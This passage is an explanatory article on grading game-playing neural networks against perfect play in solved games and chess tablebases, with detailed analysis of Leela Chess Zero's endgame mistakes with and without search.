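# How far game-playing neural networks fall short of perfect play in solved games and endgames

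## Perfect play, solved games and how mistakes are counted

A game is solved when someone has worked out what happens if both sides play perfectly. Connect Four is solved, and so is chess once seven or fewer pieces remain on the board. In such positions a computer can determine with certainty whether the player to move wins, draws or loses, and which moves keep that result. Solved games are therefore a good test for programs that learned to play in some other way, especially programs like AlphaZero, in which a neural network improves by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat leading chess, shogi and Go programs in 2017, and researchers have since trained similar agents for many other games.

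Developers usually report the strength of a game-playing agent as a rating or a match score. Both compare one player with another, and Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* that neither provides an absolute reference. An agent can win every match and still throw away won positions if its opponents don't exploit its mistakes. In a solved game one can count how often that happens, although the result depends a good deal on what one counts as a mistake and which positions one checks.

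### The value of a position

The games in question have two players who move in turn, no dice, no hidden cards, and an end. Write $s$ for a position and score it from the side of the player to move: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The rules fix the score of a finished game. Every other position takes its score from the positions one move later:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\,\bigl[-V^*(f(s,a))\bigr]$$

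Here $V^*(s)$ is the game-theoretic value of position $s$, $a$ runs over the legal moves, and $f(s,a)$ is the position after move $a$. The opponent moves next, so the minus sign converts the opponent's value for that position into the player's. Suppose a player has three legal moves, leading to positions worth +1, +1 and 0 to the opponent. These are worth −1, −1 and 0 to the player, so the position is a draw and only the third move keeps the draw.

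The formula can also be used to compute the values, by starting with arbitrary ones and repeatedly applying the rule to every position at once. Boige and colleagues note that the values are exact after at most as many rounds as the longest game has plies (a ply is one move by one player). For Connect Four, that means at most 42 rounds. The difficulty is that each round must cover every position, and even Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion of them.

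Because the starting position has a single value, two perfect players would reach the same result every time. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), infer that even the best AlphaZero-style players must make mistakes, since their games against themselves end with different results. In 100 games of Go between AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, White won 52 and Black won 48 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Whatever the true value of the empty board, at least 48 of those games ended with the wrong result, so each of them contained at least one move that spoiled the correct one. Identifying that move, or who played it, would require an oracle, meaning a solver or database that gives the exact value of any position in its range.

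### Ultra-weak, weak and strong solutions

A game can be "solved" in different senses, and *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) sets out the usual scale. An ultra-weak solution establishes the value of the starting position, possibly without providing a strategy. The standard example is Hex, where a short argument proves that the first player can force a win from an empty board of any size but doesn't show how. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the value from the start. Checkers has had one for years, and *Othello is Solved* (2023) reported one for Othello on the full 8×8 board. A strong solution covers every position that can arise from the start, including those reached only through bad play.

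Grading an agent calls for a strong solution, because a weak one need only contain the positions that can arise while one side follows the solution's strategy. An agent under test will leave those positions with its first unusual move, and the weak solution may not cover the ones that follow. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) proposes a class between weak and strong, but researchers have mostly had solutions covering every position in the small games and endgames where they have graded neural networks.

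Connect Four shows how long it can take to get from a weak solution to a strong one. James Allen solved the game in 1988, and Victor Allis did so independently 15 days later. John Tromp then built a database of all positions after eight plies, which in practice amounted to a strong solution because a search program can solve any deeper position within seconds. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) provided the first complete look-up table. Böck's program first generates all positions ply by ply, then works back from the full board. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, drawn if no move wins but some move draws, and lost otherwise. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core and produced an 89.6 GB table.

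### How a tablebase is built, and how far tablebases reach

An endgame tablebase is the equivalent for chess endgames of Böck's table for Connect Four. But chess pieces can move back and forth, so the game does not progress toward a full board with each ply, as Connect Four does. Retrograde analysis, the method used to build a tablebase, starts from the checkmates and works backward.

The program first marks every checkmated position as lost in zero plies. It then marks every position with a move to one of these as won in one. A position is lost only if every legal move leads to a position already marked as won for the opponent, so the program next finds the positions with at least one such move, checks their other moves, and marks those with no other kind of move as lost in two. It alternates these two steps until a round marks no new positions. Any position still unmarked is a draw.

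Captures and promotions lead to positions outside the table, so tables have to be built in a certain order. A capture leads to an endgame with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables have to exist already. A promotion leads to one with the same number of pieces but one pawn fewer, so among endgames of the same size, the pawnless ones come first. This takes a lot of work. According to Lichess' *Op1*, an article from the free chess site that hosts the largest public tables, the eight-piece ending with rook and three pawns against rook and pawn depends on 175 other eight-piece endings. Allowing promotion only to a queen would cut that to 8 but give wrong results for some positions.

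Most tables also store a distance, but they measure it in different ways. Depth to mate counts the moves to checkmate. Depth to conversion counts the moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. The Syzygy tables, which chess engines commonly use, store the distance to the next capture, pawn move or mate, because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. A perfect move by one of these measures can be slower than necessary by another. All the tables give the same win, draw or loss for a position, except where the 50-move rule prevents a win.

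Chess endgame tablebases are complete for positions with up to seven pieces. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, reports 423,836,835,667,331 distinct legal seven-piece positions, stored in 18.4 TB of files. In the position that takes longest, White needs 1,034 plies to force a winning capture.

Only some eight-piece positions have been solved. In early 2026 Lichess put online a set of tables by Marc Bourzutschky that covers positions with at least one "opposing pair", a white and a black pawn on the same file that block each other's way to promotion. Neither pawn can promote without a capture somewhere, so the tables can be computed without the enormous pawnless eight-piece tables. The set holds about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions in 63 TiB, and Bourzutschky and his collaborators have extended the idea to some nine-piece positions with two opposing pairs. In the TalkChess forum thread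 *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, Ronald de Man, who wrote the Syzygy generator and posts as syzygy, announced a program in 2026 that could in principle produce a full eight-piece set on ordinary hardware. He later reported in the same thread that he had made two of the 2,520 tables, one of them for six knights and a king against a bare king. He estimated the complete set at 1.5 to 2 petabytes and did not expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030.

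### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move. The value $v$ is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result of the game, and the part of the network that computes it is called the value head. Researchers use "raw policy" to mean playing the move with the highest policy probability, with no look-ahead.

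In normal play a search sits on top of the network. It is called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), although AlphaZero's version contains none of the random playouts that gave the method its name. Each simulation starts at the current position and goes down the tree of positions examined so far, choosing at every step the move with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

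$Q$ is the average value the search has found so far after the move, $P$ the move's policy probability, $N$ the number of visits to the position, $n$ the number of visits to the move, and $c$ a constant that sets how much the search explores. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update the averages along the path. After a fixed number of simulations, called the search budget, the agent plays the move with the most visits. During training, it may instead draw a move at random in proportion to the visits.

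An invented example with two possible moves shows the effect of the second term. The network gives the first move a probability of 0.99, and that move's average value stays at 0.2. The second move gets a probability of 0.01, and the program counts an unvisited move as $Q = 0$. With $c = 3$, the setting that Boige and colleagues found best for their agents, the search tries the second move only after about 190 simulations of the first. If only the second move wins, an agent limited to 100 simulations will miss the win because its search never tries that move.

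Training closes the loop. The agent plays games against itself, with search on both sides. For each position that occurs, it stores the share of visits $\pi$ that the search gave to each move, and at the end of the game it adds the result $z$. The network then adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the value towards the actual result, the second moves the policy $p$ towards the move probabilities from the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then plays the next batch of games.

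This loop never uses $V^*$. The value head learns how the agent's own games tend to end, which matches the game-theoretic value only if the agent plays perfectly from that point on. The network also learns only from positions in its own games, weighted by how often they occur (the self-play distribution).

### Measuring mistakes: the first move in Connect Four

Haque and colleagues define a mistake as a move that worsens the game-theoretic outcome, turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Under this definition, winning slowly is not a mistake, and no mistake is possible in a lost position.

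The first move in Connect Four is a convenient example because it can win, draw or lose. The centre column wins, the two columns beside it draw and the outer four lose, matching the totals in Böck's count of positions after one ply. After starting in the centre, the first player can force four in a row by ply 41. Anyone can check such positions with Pons's public solver, in *Rules of the Game*, which shows a score for every column, positive for a winning move and negative for a losing one.

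So the empty board has the value +1, and six of the seven moves are mistakes. The error rate per decision is the number of mistakes divided by the number of decisions tested. The match rate is the share of moves that are among the oracle's best. Regret accounts for how much value each move gives up. It is the average of $V^*(s) + V^*(f(s,a))$, the value before the move minus the player's value after it. On the empty board, this difference is 0 for the centre column, 1 for a neighbouring column and 2 for an outer column. Boige and colleagues separately count blunders, which they define as moves that turn a win directly into a loss.

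Three imaginary players each choose a first move many times. One picks columns at random. The other two play the centre column nine times out of ten. The rest of the time, one of them plays a neighbouring column and the other plays an outer one.

| Player | Error rate per decision | Match rate | Regret | Blunders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86% | 14% | 1.43 | 57% |
| Strays to a neighbouring column | 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 0% |
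| Strays to an outer column | 10% | 90% | 0.20 | 10% |

The last two players have the same error rate and the same match rate. Only regret and the blunder count tell them apart.

On the empty board, match rate and error rate add up to 100%, but in other positions they may not. Suppose a player can win in either 5 plies or 11. If the oracle reports only win, draw or loss, both moves count as correct. If it also ranks wins by speed, as Pons's solver does, only the quicker one counts as a match. An agent that always takes the slower win therefore has an error rate of zero and a match rate of zero. This affects some published Connect Four figures.

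The value head can also be graded, by the average distance between its prediction and $V^*$. If an agent always opens in the centre but wins only 80% of its training games as first player and loses the rest, its value head will learn about 0.6 for the empty board. That is off by 0.4, although the agent's first move is perfect. Boige and colleagues give the simplest case of a wrong value function that still ranks all moves correctly, which is one that is off by the same constant everywhere.

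The remaining measure is the error rate over complete games. The agent plays the oracle from a set of openings, and the evaluators count the share of games in which it gets a worse result than perfect play would have given it. A first player who begins beside the centre has already given up the win, and one who begins in the centre has up to 20 more moves in which it could still lose it. An agent that moves second from the empty board cannot err by this measure, because a perfect opponent wins whatever it does.

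The choice of openings affects the measured error rate. For 7×7 Hex, Boige and colleagues used 128 openings, of which 64 are won and 64 lost according to the solver. If the lost openings stay in the denominator, even the worst possible agent has an error rate of only 50%. Their error rates for Hex and Connect Four are also not comparable, because the oracles play differently. The Connect Four oracle delays a loss for as long as it can, which forces the agent to prove its win in full, while the Hex oracle plays arbitrarily once it is losing.

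### Which positions enter the count

An average error rate depends on which positions are tested. Haque and colleagues tested their chess program on every distinct legal position of the three- and four-piece endgames in which the choice of move can affect the result. Leaving out the other positions is sensible, since no agent can go wrong there, but it gives a higher error rate than counting every position would. In Böck's table of Connect Four positions after eight plies, for example, 44,975 of the 184,275 are already lost for the player to move. Including them makes about a quarter of the test trivial, at least if the oracle ignores how quickly the game is lost.

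When there are too many positions to test them all, evaluators test a sample. Boige and colleagues drew two sets of 1,500 Connect Four positions. The first set came from games between random players. Such games tend to end early and often reach wild positions, so the researchers balanced the sample by the number of moves played and the number still to come. The second set came from games in which the perfect solver played against itself with an occasional random move, which gives positions closer to those of serious play. Evaluators could also take positions from the agent's own games. This is the fairest test of how the agent performs in practice, but it is the least likely to find its blind spots, because the agent has trained on similar positions.

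Chess positions that are rare among all legal positions can be common in real games. Positions with an opposing pair of pawns make up 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but Lichess found that they account for about half of the eight-piece endings in its own games and in databases of master and engine games. Such pairs are common in play because each side starts with eight pawns facing the other's eight, and one pair usually survives. If an agent erred in 2% of the positions with an opposing pair and in 0.1% of the others, its error rate would be 0.12% over all legal eight-piece positions and 1.05% over those from real games.

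Calculating a separate error rate for each level of difficulty helps show whether mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated in a few hard positions. Haque and colleagues measure difficulty by decision depth, which is the number of plies to mate in a won position, or the longest mate that a losing move would allow in a drawn one.

### From single moves to whole games

Small rates per move add up over a game. Haque and colleagues publish mistake counts for a strong network of the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, and pooled over all their endgames these come to 0.23% of positions for the raw policy. If every decision carried that risk independently, a player facing 30 decisions would spoil

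$$1 - (1 - 0.0023)^{30} \approx 6.7\%$$

of its games, or about one in fifteen.

The formula is useful as a warning but predicts poorly, because the decisions in a game are not independent and mistakes cluster in certain kinds of position. If all the risk fell on one game in ten, the agent would err in 2.3% of its decisions in those games and never in the others. The average error rate per decision would be unchanged, but the share of spoiled games would drop to 5%. If all the risk fell on one game in a hundred, that share would drop to 1%.

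Other effects push the figure up. The opponent influences which positions arise, and one that resists as long as possible will keep the agent in difficult positions, where an average over all legal positions doesn't show how well the agent will play. An agent without randomness also makes the same move whenever a position recurs. If it misplays a position, it loses every game that reaches it, and an opponent that can force that position can do so every time.

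A chess player can also fail to win a won ending without making a counted mistake. The player can shuffle pieces for 50 moves and end up with a draw, even though a tablebase that ignores the 50-move rule rates the position as won after each move. Haque and colleagues list this among the questions they leave open. It cannot happen in Connect Four, where every move fills a cell. In chess, this possibility is a reason to treat an error rate per position as incomplete until the agent has also played the games out.

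### What "superhuman" requires

The claim that AlphaZero is superhuman rests on matches against other programs, not against people. Silver and colleagues report 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against the chess program Stockfish, and 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against the shogi program Elmo, at one minute per move. Both opponents were strong by human standards. Chess programs had been beating world champions since Deep Blue in 1997, and Stockfish was the 2016 computer champion. Elmo was the reigning computer champion in shogi, where the best programs had recently defeated human champions. The results are good evidence about the agent as it played, with search and a minute per move, but they do not automatically extend to the raw policy of the same network.

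Many of the agents that researchers have graded against oracles have no such record. AlphaZero's self-play ran on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors, while the AlphaZero agents that Boige and colleagues trained for Connect Four used a single graphics card, often a model from 2017, for three hours to two days. These agents are sound research tools, but using the same algorithm as a superhuman program does not make them superhuman. A high rating from self-play does not show that an agent is superhuman either, because it only compares the agent with earlier versions of itself.

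Before calling an agent superhuman, one would want to see it beat strong human players, or programs that reliably beat them, in the same game, on the same board size and with the search budget used in the test. In a solved game, one can instead give people and the agent the same positions and score both against the same oracle, but the result applies only to those positions. A chess program can be far better than any human over a whole game even if its endgame play contributes little to that advantage.

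### Awari, 2002: two champion programs marked by a database

Researchers used perfect databases to mark strong programs before AlphaZero existed. Awari is an African board game with two rows of six pits and 48 stones, and the player who captures more than 24 stones wins. In *Awari is Solved* (2002), Romein and Bal report that they calculated the value of all 889,063,398,406 positions by retrograde analysis, in 51 hours on a machine with 144 processors. With perfect play, the game is a draw. They then marked every move of an eight-game match from the 2000 Computer Olympiad between Marvin and Softwari, two programs of world-champion level. Both programs had endgame databases for positions with up to 34 stones, so the games stopped when they reached those positions, and the marks cover only the earlier play.

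Two of the eight games were flawless, both short draws, though observers had expected nearly perfect play throughout. In the other six, the programs made mistakes while still in their opening books, sometimes as early as the third move. Marvin chose a best move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%. Marvin lost an average of 0.27 points per move and Softwari 0.25, where a point is one more stone for the opponent to capture. Romein and Bal estimated that at that rate either program would lose to the database by about 27 to 21.

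These figures are stricter than the count of mistakes defined above, because any move that gives up a stone counts as wrong even if the winner stays the same. Dividing the points lost by the share of wrong moves gives about 1.5 points per wrong move for Marvin and 1.9 for Softwari, so Softwari made fewer wrong moves but lost more points on each one. Softwari still did slightly better on both points lost and share of wrong moves, but it lost the match by 3.5 to 4.5. Marvin won the deciding game despite playing 13 wrong moves.

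## Leela Chess Zero in chess endgames of three to five pieces

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess program that follows the published design of AlphaZero. Volunteers' computers generate its self-play games, and anyone can download its networks. In 2021 Haque and colleagues had Lc0 choose a move in more than 20 million endgame positions and checked every choice against tablebases. Haque's master's thesis of the same year describes the work in more detail and adds a five-piece endgame.

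Lc0 is arguably superhuman when it plays with normal thinking time. By the project's own account, it passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020. According to a download page of the Leela Chess Zero project, a network labelled T60 won the 17th season of TCEC, a championship for chess programs. The stronger of the two networks that Haque and colleagues tested has the same label and size. But a program in a championship searches far more than the 400 to 1,600 simulations per move used in their test. The Leela Chess Zero wiki reports about 22,000 positions per second on the TCEC server in an earlier season, and at that speed 1,600 simulations take less than a tenth of a second. A larger network would be slower, though not by enough to close the gap. The championship record is therefore weak evidence of how well Lc0 plays with so few simulations, and even weaker evidence of how well its raw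 policy plays.

### The networks and the positions

Both networks come from T60, a training run that began in 2019. The strong one was the best of the run up to May 2021, with a self-play rating of 3062. The weak one, rated 1717, was taken 60 updates after the random start. The strong network is also larger, with 30 blocks of 384 filters compared with 24 blocks of 320, so the gap between them reflects size as well as longer training.

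The researchers ran Lc0 version 0.27 with its default settings, except that they turned off "smart pruning" and limited the search to one processor thread. Smart pruning stops searching less promising moves early, which AlphaZero does not do. With several threads, Lc0 may choose different moves in the same position from one run to the next. They tested the raw policy, with no search, and searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations, which are about half, equal to and double the number Lc0 uses per move in its training games. Larger searches required too much computation, as the endgame of king and queen against king and queen already took 30 days.

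Each endgame's code lists White's pieces in capitals and Black's in lowercase. K is a king, Q a queen, R a rook and P a pawn, so KQkr means king and queen against king and rook. Either side may be to move. The three-piece endgames were KPk, KQk and KRk. For four pieces, the researchers used only endgames in which each side has two pieces and a fair number of wins, which left KQkq, KQkr, KRkr, KPkp, KPkq and KPkr. Bishops and knights appear only when a pawn promotes to one.

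In these nine endgames, Haque and colleagues tested every position in which the choice of move matters, counting mirror images and other equivalent positions as one. This saves a lot of time, but an AlphaZero-style network doesn't automatically treat a position and its mirror image alike, so it could play one correctly and the other wrongly. The researchers leave testing for this to future work.

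### Mistakes with and without search

The table gives the number of mistakes by each version of the program. The two total rows are sums of the published counts.

| Endgame | Positions | Weak, raw | Weak, 400 | Weak, 800 | Weak, 1,600 | Strong, raw | Strong, 400 | Strong, 800 | Strong, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPk | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KQk | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
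| KRk | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three pieces, total | 54,031 | 568 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KQkq | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 8,999 | 4,429 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| KQkr | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 2,562 | 1,547 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| KRkr | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 1,717 | 644 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KPkp | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 28,678 | 19,066 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
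| KPkq | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 27,395 | 18,756 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| KPkr | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 46,308 | 35,549 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| Four pieces, total | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 115,659 | 79,991 | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

The strong network plays three-piece endgames almost perfectly without search and perfectly with 400 simulations. In four-piece endgames, the raw policy makes mistakes in 47,581 of 20.6 million positions (0.23%), and 400 simulations reduce that to 714 (0.0035%). KPkp, with a pawn on each side, has the most mistakes at every search budget, though the count falls from 20,884 with the raw policy to 423 with 400 simulations.

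The earlier rough estimate was that the raw policy, making 30 independent decisions per game, would spoil one game in fifteen. With 400 simulations, the estimate drops to about one in a thousand.

Search reduces the strong network's mistakes by a much larger factor than the weak network's. In four-piece endgames, the first 400 simulations cut the weak network's mistakes by a factor of 12 and the strong network's by a factor of 67. After that, each doubling of the number of simulations cuts the weak network's mistakes by a factor of about 1.5 and the strong network's by about 2.8. A better network gives the search better moves to try and better evaluations to average, so the same number of simulations removes a larger share of the mistakes.

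Search can't always make up for poor training. Over the six four-piece endgames, the weak network makes more mistakes with 1,600 simulations than the strong one makes without search. In KQkr, however, the weak network does slightly better with 400 simulations than the strong one does without search.

If the strong network's mistakes kept falling by a factor of 2.8 with each doubling of the number of simulations, four more doublings, to 25,600, would leave one or two mistakes in the whole set. This estimate is unreliable because the last mistakes are likely to be the hardest to eliminate with more search.

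### Where the mistakes gather

Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by decision depth and found that the strong network's raw policy errs most often at depths with few positions, even where those depths are small and the positions look easy. The number of positions at a depth predicts the error rate better than the depth itself, both in this endgame and in the other four-piece endgames.

They suggest that the network learns common kinds of positions better than rare ones. But they counted the legal positions at each depth, which may not reflect how many appeared in training. A depth with few legal positions could still be common in games. Counting the positions in the self-play data would show whether their explanation is right, and they list that as future work.

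With a search of 400 simulations, the number of positions at a depth no longer matters in KQkr, and all the remaining mistakes are at high decision depths. This makes sense because the search tree can reach a checkmate a few plies away, which gives the program an exact result in place of the network's estimate. Among the deeper positions, however, the error rate does not simply rise with depth. Haque and colleagues also found some mistakes at shallow depths in KQkq and KPkq even after 400 simulations, as the appendix to the thesis shows.

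According to the paper, the program plays drawn positions more accurately than won ones in many of the endgames, with KQkr as the main exception. Checking this claim requires correcting two rows of the paper's error rates.

For KPkr, the paper prints an error rate of 0.411% for won positions at 400 simulations, twice the rate it prints for the raw policy. This is impossible, because the program made only 196 mistakes in this endgame at 400 simulations, and a rate of 0.411% would require fewer than 48,000 of the 5.5 million positions to be wins. The row makes sense if its eight numbers are in the wrong order, with each search budget's win rate followed by its draw rate, instead of four win rates followed by four draw rates as the columns indicate. Read this way, the raw policy's total implies that about 18% of the positions are draws, and with that share the other rates reproduce the published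 totals of 196, 73 and 26 mistakes. The thesis gives the rates as logarithms, in the same wrong order.

The KPkq row has a different error: its rates are written as fractions instead of percentages, so they are a hundred times too small. One of them also has a misplaced digit and reads 10.07, where the count of mistakes gives 1.07. The strong network's error rates, with both rows corrected, are shown below. The share of draws is estimated from the published rates and totals.

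| Endgame | Draws among tested positions | Raw policy, wins | Raw policy, draws | 400 simulations, wins | 400 simulations, draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQkq | 55% | 0.296% | 0.027% | 0.0032% | 0.0005% |
| KQkr | 5% | 0.153% | 2.01% | 0.0014% | 0.0293% |
| KRkr | 68% | 0.023% | 0.004% | 0 | 0 |
| KPkp | 32% | 0.439% | 0.445% | 0.0102% | 0.0062% |
| KPkq | 14% | 0.118% | 0.294% | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
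| KPkr | 18% | 0.202% | 0.411% | 0.0033% | 0.0049% |

The raw policy errs more often on draws than on wins in four of the six endgames, although the difference in KPkp is tiny. So draws are not generally easier. In all six endgames, it errs more often on whichever result is rarer.

Queen against rook (KQkr) is the extreme case. The queen normally wins, and draws make up only about 5% of the tested positions, but they account for more than 40% of the raw policy's mistakes. The policy goes wrong in 2% of these draws, which is roughly 1,700 of its 4,011 mistakes in this endgame. The 5% is inferred from the mistake totals. The paper gives 3.4%, probably because that figure also counts positions that are already lost.

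More search can increase the number of mistakes in some kinds of position. In KQkq, the published rates correspond to 6 mistakes in drawn positions at 400 simulations, 9 at 800 and 6 at 1,600, so in some positions a longer search must have replaced a correct move with a wrong one. The total still falls because mistakes in won positions drop from 30 to 15 to none.

### How search corrects a policy, and how it spoils one

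Haque and colleagues followed the search step by step in four positions. Qg1 means the queen moves to g1 (column g, row 1), and a pawn move is written as the destination square alone. The values below are the value head's estimates of the position after each move, from the point of view of the player who moved.

In one position, Leela Chess Zero's raw policy prefers a drawing move to a winning one, and search corrects the mistake. White has a king on a7 and a queen on d3, Black has a king on c6 and a queen on h1, and it is Black's turn. The check Qg1 forces mate within five plies, while the check Qa1 only draws. The policy gives Qa1 a probability of 0.1065 and Qg1 a probability of 0.0974. The value head correctly rates Qg1 higher, at 0.3477 compared with 0.0067 for Qa1.

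The selection rule from the AlphaZero search shows how this plays out. Take $c = 3$ as in the earlier example (Lc0's own setting may differ), and suppose the search has made 25 visits in all, one of them to each of these two moves. Their scores are

$$\text{Qg1: } 0.3477 + 3 \times 0.0974 \times \tfrac{5}{2} = 1.0782$$

$$\text{Qa1: } 0.0067 + 3 \times 0.1065 \times \tfrac{5}{2} = 0.8055$$

Qa1's higher probability gives it an advantage of only 0.07 here, while Qg1's value is higher by 0.34. If the averages do not change, Qg1 gets its second and third visits before Qa1 gets its second. In the actual search, Qg1 had the best average after only a few simulations. Search corrects most policy mistakes in this way. The policy ranks two moves in the wrong order, but the value head gives a higher value to the position after the better move.

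**The policy and the search are both wrong.** White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7. Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, which is giving check. Kd3 and Kd5 win, but Kc3 only draws because Black can move the rook to b6. If White then promotes to a queen, the rook gives check on c6, and taking the rook with the queen is stalemate.

| Move | True result | Policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kc3 | draw | 0.3229 | 0.9144 |
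| Kd3 | win | 0.2838 | 0.8501 |
| Kd5 | win | 0.2776 | 0.3855 |

Both outputs of the network favour the drawing move, Kc3. The value head rates the position after Kc3 at 0.91, almost a certain win, when the correct value is 0, and it gives lower values to the two winning moves, Kd3 and Kd5. If these values stayed fixed, the selection rule with $c = 3$ would give Kc3 about 1,190 of the first 1,600 visits, Kd3 about 350 and Kd5 about 60. A value difference of 0.06 is enough to give Kc3 more than three times as many visits as Kd3.

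The values change slowly as the search gets deeper, because each average still includes all the early estimates. Haque and colleagues extended this search beyond the usual 1,600 simulations and found that Kc3 kept the highest average until about 6,000. Lc0 did not switch to Kd3 until about 12,000 simulations, because Kd3 first had to overtake the lead in visits that Kc3 had built up.

**A short search can overturn the policy's correct choice.** White has a king on c5 and a queen on g1, and Black has a king on a7 and a queen on a8. White's king stands between its own queen and Black's king, so moving it off the diagonal gives check. Kb5 wins in 23 plies, while Kd6 only draws. The policy gives Kb5 a slightly higher probability than Kd6 (0.0728 to 0.0702), but the value head rates Kd6 slightly higher (0.2834 to 0.2707). Over the first 400 simulations, the positions after Kd6 get better evaluations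 on average, and Lc0 chooses Kd6. As the search continues, the evaluations after Kb5 improve, and at 800 simulations Lc0 chooses Kb5.

In another position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, and White is to move. Advancing the pawn to d4 wins, but Kb3 only draws. The policy again gives the winning move the higher score, 0.3563 to 0.3480, but the value head gives Kb3 the higher score, 0.1457 to 0.1053. Lc0 plays Kb3 in every search tested, at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations.

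After d4, both pawns promote to queens, White's first. White then drives Black's king with checks to a square between the two queens. A last check along the bottom row, on the 15th ply, forces the king aside and wins Black's queen. The value head rates the positions shortly before the end as certain wins, at 0.99 or more, but its estimates stay close to a draw for most of the line before that, so they give the search little guidance. The search reaches the winning positions at about 2,200 simulations, the average value for d4 rises sharply, and from 2,700 simulations on, Lc0 plays the right move.

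In the last two positions the program would have done better without search, at least at some budgets. The reason is that the policy's influence fades as the visits accumulate. In the pawn race, suppose d4 and Kb3 have 800 visits each. With $c = 3$, the policy's preference for d4 then adds

$$3 \times (0.3563 - 0.3480) \times \frac{\sqrt{1600}}{801} \approx 0.001$$

to its score. The difference in the initial values is 0.04 in the other direction. A long search therefore depends almost entirely on the value head, and if the value head is wrong about most of the positions that follow, averaging more of its estimates doesn't help. Only the positions further down the tree, where the evaluations are better or the game is over, can correct the average.

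The thesis lists every position that the raw policy plays correctly and all three searches play wrongly. With four pieces, there are only 19 among 20.6 million positions, 17 in KPkp and 2 in KPkr. They make up about one in five of the 89 mistakes that remain at 1,600 simulations, and about a third of those in KPkp (17 of 52).

### Five pieces

To check whether the results hold for larger endgames, Haque and colleagues added KQRkq, in which White has an extra rook. It has about 122 million distinct legal positions, too many to test in full, so they drew a random 1% sample. After they removed positions where the choice of move cannot matter, 830,716 remained, 18% of them draws. The table shows the strong network's error rates. The four-piece column comes from the totals above.

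| Search budget | Four pieces, all six endgames | KQRkq, all | KQRkq, wins | KQRkq, draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw policy | 0.231% | 1.857% | 1.137% | 5.186% |
| 400 | 0.0035% | 0.086% | 0.040% | 0.297% |
| 800 | 0.0012% | 0.052% | 0.025% | 0.170% |
| 1,600 | 0.0004% | 0.028% | 0.011% | 0.105% |

In the five-piece endgames, the raw policy errs eight times as often as in the four-piece endgames, and with 1,600 simulations the error rate is about 65 times as high. Search still removes most of the mistakes, but each doubling of the simulations now removes less than half of those that remain. The raw policy again does worst on the rarer result, here the draw, and throws away about one draw in nineteen.

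The thesis concludes that play gets worse as the number of pieces grows. That may well be true, but a single five-piece endgame is weak evidence for it, and the researchers chose that endgame, KQRkq, partly because it contains very long wins. Error rates also vary widely among endgames with the same number of pieces. The raw policy's error rate is more than 40 times as high in KPkp as in KRkr, both four-piece endgames, while the two averages differ by a factor of eight.

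The first move of a long win can be easy for Leela to choose. In the longest win in KQRkq, White needs 131 plies to force mate. White's king is in check and has four legal moves, of which two win, one draws and one loses. The policy gives its highest probability to a winning move, Kb3, the value head also rates it highest, and the search prefers it throughout. The search visits the losing move, Ka1, only twice in 1,600 simulations, and the second visit reaches the end of the game. The position was not in the random sample, and this test covers only the first of the 66 moves White would need. Still, it shows that decision depth measures how far away the end is, while the difficulty of a decision also depends on how easily the network can distinguish the candidate moves.

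The opposite case is a win in 43 plies, with White's king on d5, rook on e7 and queen on g1 against Black's king on a8 and queen on f5. White is in check. Kd4 and Re5 win, and the other three legal moves draw. The policy and value heads both rank Re5 first, so the raw policy and searches of up to 36 simulations choose a winning move. Then the average value of Kd6, a drawing move, overtakes that of Re5. Later Kc6, another drawing move, leads until 80,187 simulations, when Lc0 settles on Kd4.

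In game research, search pathology means that a deeper search gives a worse decision than a shallow one. The conference paper concludes that deep search eventually overcame such errors in the endgames it covered. It did so in this position too, but only after 80,187 simulations, about 50 times the largest budget in the main test and 100 times the usual training budget. During self-play, Lc0 would therefore give up this win whenever it reached the position and followed its search. At the speed the wiki gives for the TCEC server, 80,187 simulations take about four seconds, so the same program might well find the win in a championship game.

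In KQRkq, the policy gets 27 positions right that all three searches get wrong. That is more than in the four-piece endgames, although the sample is much smaller. These positions make up about 12% of the roughly 230 mistakes left at 1,600 simulations, compared with one in five with four pieces.

### Whether tablebases had corrected the training data

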